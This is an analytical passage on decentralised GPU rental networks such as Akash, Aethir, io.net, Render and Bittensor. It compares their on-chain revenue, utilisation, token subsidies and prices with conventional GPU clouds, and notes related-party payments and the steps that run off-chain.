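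Lease revenue fell by 45% that quarter, even though the number of new leases rose by 27% to 43,540, so revenue per new lease dropped from about $13 to $6. Business seems to have recovered since. DefiLlama lists $314,304 in fees for the 30 days to early December 2026. If it counts the same payments as Messari, Akash earned more in those 30 days than in the first quarter.

Aethir (2026) reported $127.8 million in revenue for 2025. DefiLlama's monthly totals, which come from the blockchain, confirm this figure, adding up to $127.9 million. The figure counts everything that renters paid for GPU services, of which Aethir keeps 20%, or about $25.6 million. The difference between total payments and Aethir's share may explain why *DePIN's Revenue Reckoning* (Noda), a post on a blockchain services company's blog, gives Aethir's revenue as $127 million but on-chain revenue for the whole sector, including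 Aethir, as $72 million.

The blockchain doesn't show who the renters are. Own Your Mind's *Aethir hired its own biggest holder* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on decentralised AI, found that only 61 addresses had ever paid Aethir service fees, averaging about $3 million each. Aethir advertises more than 150 "partners & customers", though one address could pay for several of them.

One of Aethir's customers, Axe Compute, has close ties to it. Axe Compute, formerly a cancer-diagnostics business, owns or has rights to about 15% of the maximum supply of Aethir's token, ATH, and the Aethir Foundation owns shares in the company. In October 2025 Aethir said the company was investing in ATH and using the tokens to book compute on the platform, which added to Aethir's revenue. Axe Compute's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was only $35,000, according to Quartr's *Axe Compute (AGPU) Q2 2026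 earnings summary*, so it can't have been reselling much compute by then. Aethir had already taken in $101 million of its 2025 total by the end of September, so Axe Compute's bookings can't account for most of that year's payments, but they make later figures harder to interpret.

Customer payments on Aethir fell from $39.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $12.1 million in the second quarter of 2026. Measured in Aethir's token, ATH, they more than tripled over a year, because prices are set in dollars and customers need more tokens to pay them when ATH is cheap. *Own Your Mind* warns that the token burn Aethir announced in August 2026 would look most impressive when the company's business was doing worst.

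Noda puts io.net's annualised revenue at $20 million as of October 2025, while the headline of SolanaFloor's *io net crosses 20 million in total network earnings* gives the same figure as the total to date. Noda also mentions $12 million in monthly transactions, which would come to $144 million a year, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing. Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2026) supports a firmer minimum of $2.9 million in revenue for the second half of 2025, because io.net used part of its revenue to buy back that much of its own token.

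Bittensor's revenue reached $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wu. That figure covers the whole network, including subnets unrelated to GPU rental.

### GPUs offered and GPUs rented

Messari's data imply that renters used about 25% of Akash's GPUs in both the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, they used an average of 84 out of 334 GPUs. Those numbers were down 57.4% and 57.5% respectively from the previous quarter, when renters had therefore used about 197 out of 786. Javed gives a much higher average utilisation of 60% for 2025, and Noda says that it was above 80% "heading into 2026".

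TokenPost reports utilisation of 33.7%, which is the ratio of the 84 rented GPUs to the 250 idle ones instead of to all 334. Crypto AI Tracker's *Akash Network* (2026) seems to have a similar problem. It gives a capacity of 587 GPUs for late 2025, almost exactly the number that were idle. It also reports that utilisation fell by 46% in that quarter. This would put utilisation in the previous quarter at about 46%, or 62% by TokenPost's method, so Akash's figure of 60% may be fair for the summer by that method. These data do not support a figure of 80% for the end of the year.

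A GPU listed as idle isn't always available to rent. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested Akash for SemiAnalysis (*Akash Network*) and could not get an H100 or H200. They then requested an RTX 4090 and gave up after a few hours without receiving a bid. One attempt can't show how often this happens, but a network with three-quarters of its GPUs idle should have been able to supply one RTX 4090.

Aethir's hardware count is even harder to interpret. The company claims more than 440,000 "GPU containers" and 1.5 billion hours of compute. Dividing renters' payments by those hours gives roughly nine cents an hour, while an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. At the H100 price, all of Aethir's 2025 payments would have rented only about 5,300 H100s for the whole year. Most of the containers must therefore be much weaker than an H100, perhaps slices of gaming cards.

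io.net said in October 2026 that it had delivered more than 34 million compute hours. If these are GPU-hours, and if it delivered nearly all of them after its token launched in June 2024, about 1,700 GPUs were working at any one time. This fits reasonably well with the 2,000 to 7,000 devices that Wu counts as active on a typical day, and not at all with the 327,000 on io.net's register.

| Network | Renters' payments | GPUs on offer | Utilisation | Token subsidy | Concentration |
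|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | $3.2m in 2025; $0.25m in Q1 2026 | 334 (Q1 2026) | 25% (Q1 2026) | New AKT worth about $16m a year, mostly for stakers (June 2026 price) | 58 providers (Q1 2026) |
| Render | $2.6m, Dec 2025–Nov 2026 | No comparable count | No comparable figure | More tokens issued than burned (Wu, May 2026) | A third of the year's payments fell in October 2026 |
| io.net | At least $2.9m in the second half of 2025 | 2,000–7,000 active devices (Wu, May 2026) | No comparable figure | Suppliers received about 33 times customers' recorded purchases (June 2026) | One contract worth $8m (io.net's claim, June 2026) |
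| Aethir | $127.9m in 2025; $57.7m, Dec 2025–Nov 2026 | 440,000 containers, mostly small (Aethir's claim, Jan 2026) | About 39%, if all its claimed hours fell in 2025 | $7.2m in the year to Nov 2026 | 61 paying addresses (Sept 2026) |
| Bittensor | $43m in Q1 2026, all subnets | No comparable count | No comparable figure | New TAO worth roughly $90–110m in Q1 2026 (April prices) | Richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet (Feb 2025) |

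The figures in the subsidy column are the least comparable because Akash's new tokens mainly reward people who lock up AKT to secure the blockchain, and only some of Bittensor's go to the miners who do the AI work. Akash's stakers still received new tokens worth about five times what renters spent on machines in 2025.

### Cheaper than what?

These networks usually compare their prices with those of the most expensive clouds. Rabbit's *What Is Akash Network?* lists an H100 at $1.20–$1.80 an hour on Akash and more than $4.50 on Amazon's cloud, AWS, a saving of at least 60%. Compared with the $2.74 an hour that renters were paying across the market in October 2026, the saving is 34–56%. Even this comparison is rough, because rents changed a lot during 2026 and Rabbit doesn't specify which version of the H100 is on offer or for how long.

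Slow connections between GPUs can make the ones with the lower hourly price more expensive to use. Suppose a lab needs eight H100s for one training job. It can rent eight separate machines at $1.80 per GPU-hour, or one well-connected server with eight GPUs at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Under the rating system that Li and colleagues proposed, GPUs connected only over the public internet start at half their nominal capacity for joint work, while the best-connected ones keep 95%. An hour of useful H100 time then costs $3.60 on the separate machines and $2.88 on the server, so the separate machines cost 25% more. For a job that fits on one GPU, a separate machine is still 34% cheaper. If crashes waste a tenth of its hours, its price rises to $2.00 per useful hour, which is still below the server's $2.74.

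Dividing the lease revenue in Akash's accounts by the GPU-hours rented gives $1.40 per hour for the first quarter of 2026. Renters paid less than this per GPU-hour on average, because the revenue also includes leases of ordinary processors. The figure can't be compared with the price of an H100, since most of these GPUs may have been cheap models.

Akash's claim that its AI model service costs 70–85% less than its competitors is weaker. To illustrate it, Javed compares open models on Akash with OpenAI's GPT-4, which is a different product. Aethir publishes no hourly prices, according to *io net vs aethir honest comparison for 2026*, a page by its competitor io.net. The page also says that nobody has independently verified a claim that Aethir saves customers up to 86% compared with Google Cloud.

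### Beside the conventional GPU clouds

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had revenue of $5.13 billion in 2025, according to Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda* (2026). That is 40 times what Aethir's renters paid and about 1,600 times what Akash's did. Lambda, a smaller competitor, was earning about $760 million a year by the end of 2025.

Northern Data, a mid-sized German company with about 22,000 H100s and H200s, is a closer match for Aethir. The Energy Mag's *Northern Data Touts 85% GPU Allocation as AI Infrastructure Revenue Jumps* (2026) reports revenue of €31 million for the last quarter of 2025. In the same quarter, renters paid $26.8 million on Aethir and $0.46 million on Akash. Northern Data's utilisation was 62% in December and 66% in January, and the company expected 85% by the end of March. Ordinary GPU clouds also have idle machines, but a smaller share than three-quarters.

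Quality may explain part of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* covers 85 providers. It places Vast.ai and Runpod, marketplaces that don't run on a blockchain, in Bronze, the lowest tier it recommends. Akash and Aethir are one tier below, rated "Underperforming". But Salad, which doesn't use a blockchain either, has the same rating, as do established hosting companies such as OVHcloud and Hetzner. The ratings also depend partly on security certificates and current hardware, which matter more to an AI company than to a student who wants one GPU for a weekend.

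### Renters or token rewards

io.net seems to have attracted GPUs mostly with new tokens rather than customers' money. Solana Compass cites a newsletter's June 2026 check of blockchain data, which found that customers' recorded purchases came to roughly 3% of what suppliers received. The true share may be higher, because some customers pay by card and their payments may not appear on the blockchain as purchases.

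In the same month, io.net introduced a system under which it spends at least half of the revenue left after paying suppliers on buying and burning its token. With customers' purchases at 3% of suppliers' pay, no revenue would be left. The newsletter concluded that newly issued tokens were funding most of the burn.

Chutes, a Bittensor subnet, paid out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earned from customers, according to Wu. The ratio comes from an analysis that argues against investing in Bittensor, and covers only one subnet at an early stage. In December 2025 Bittensor halved its daily issue of new TAO from 7,200 to 3,600. Wu sees this as an early test of whether customer demand will grow fast enough to fill the gap, and points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also subsidised their clouds until they were large enough to pay for themselves. But those companies could use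 profits from other businesses. On Chutes, people who buy TAO cover the difference, so customers get cheap AI only as long as investors keep buying.

Aethir is much less dependent on rewards. DefiLlama counts $7.2 million in token incentives over the year to November 2026, or about 13 cents for every dollar renters paid. The total may leave out some rewards, since Own Your Mind notes that half of the ATH supply is set aside for compute providers.

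Akash's providers depend largely on rent, and many GPUs left the network when rent fell. The numbers of GPUs rented and on offer both fell by about 57% in one quarter. The data fit either of two explanations, that owners left because they had too few customers or that a few large providers found better offers elsewhere and left their renters without machines.

Rewards paid as a fixed number of tokens also lose value when the token's price falls. By late 2026, ATH was 97% below its peak and RENDER was 92% below. An owner who had bought GPUs to earn such rewards would have quickly needed paying customers to replace the lost income.

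### Who got the GPUs

Unlike long-term contracts, these networks let a student or a small start-up rent one GPU for an afternoon without a credit check. On Akash, anyone can also list hardware without approval. Javed describes two students who trained image-recognition models on Akash's GPUs during a 24-hour programming contest. New customers get $100 in credit, although they need a payment card to claim it.

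It is much harder to show that the networks served people whom other providers had refused, because a ledger records what a renter paid but not who had turned the renter away. Wu thinks the networks could help researchers in developing countries, but observes that most of the machines are in rich countries and that slow connections limit their use elsewhere. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Aethir* that buyers on the Aethir network have to fill in a form before they can rent anything. The network has large contracts and only 61 paying addresses, and it chooses its customers much as a conventional cloud company does.

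The first half of 2026 was a good test of these marketplaces, because rents jumped, short leases nearly disappeared and small users needed an alternative more than ever. Yet the number of GPUs on offer on Akash fell by more than half from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and payments on Aethir fell by 37% from the first quarter to the second. One would expect these declines if owners take their machines to whoever signs the longest contract during a shortage, but they don't prove it, because some of Aethir's large customers may simply have finished their projects.

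Marketplaces without a blockchain did better in the same months. Vast.ai rented out nearly all its budget GPUs once Pearl mining took off, although many of the renters were miners. Salad attracts tens of thousands of home GPUs without a token, so owners can evidently sell spare capacity to strangers through an ordinary company.

All five networks mainly serve those who can pay, and someone has to choose who else gets help. io.net has a programme to give 20 million of its tokens, along with free or discounted compute, to start-ups, researchers and developers it selects. Since October 2025, Akash has let several parties pay into the escrow for one rental, so a foundation could fund a researcher's GPU without taking control of her work. The ledger would record how the foundation's money was spent, but the foundation would still have to decide which researcher to fund.

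### Steps that ran off the ledger

Only Akash matches renters with machines on its ledger, where anyone can see the request, the bids and the renter's choice. io.net records bookings on the Solana blockchain and holds payments there in escrow, but runs scheduling and billing itself. According to Solana Compass, io.net's core software is closed and token holders have no vote. Aethir matches customers with machines through servers called Indexers, which only Aethir can run, according to Own Your Mind's *Aethir Node Setup*. If Aethir moved a favoured customer to the front of the queue, the blockchain would show only that the customer had paid.

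The machines may also belong to conventional cloud companies. SemiAnalysis rented two from GPU.net, another crypto marketplace, and found that the one listed under "North America" was in a Hyperstack data centre in Montreal and the one listed under "Australia" was in a Sharon AI data centre in Melbourne. GPU.net was an additional intermediary between the renter and two ordinary clouds. Networks also resell each other's hardware. Render supplies some of io.net's GPUs, so adding up the networks' totals may count the same GPU twice.

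Public payment records are the clearest success of these marketplaces. Outsiders could check Aethir's 2025 revenue to within about 0.1% and watch it fall month by month, without waiting for company reports. By contrast, Sacra has to estimate the revenue of Lambda, a private company several times larger. Akash's public data similarly let anyone correct exaggerated utilisation figures, including those from Akash's supporters.

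But a payment record doesn't show how the payer and recipient are related. On the blockchain, a payment to Aethir from its partner Axe Compute would look like a payment from any other customer. Own Your Mind uses US securities filings to show that Axe Compute was also the largest disclosed holder of Aethir's token, and one line in an Aethir announcement to show that the Aethir Foundation owned shares in Axe Compute.
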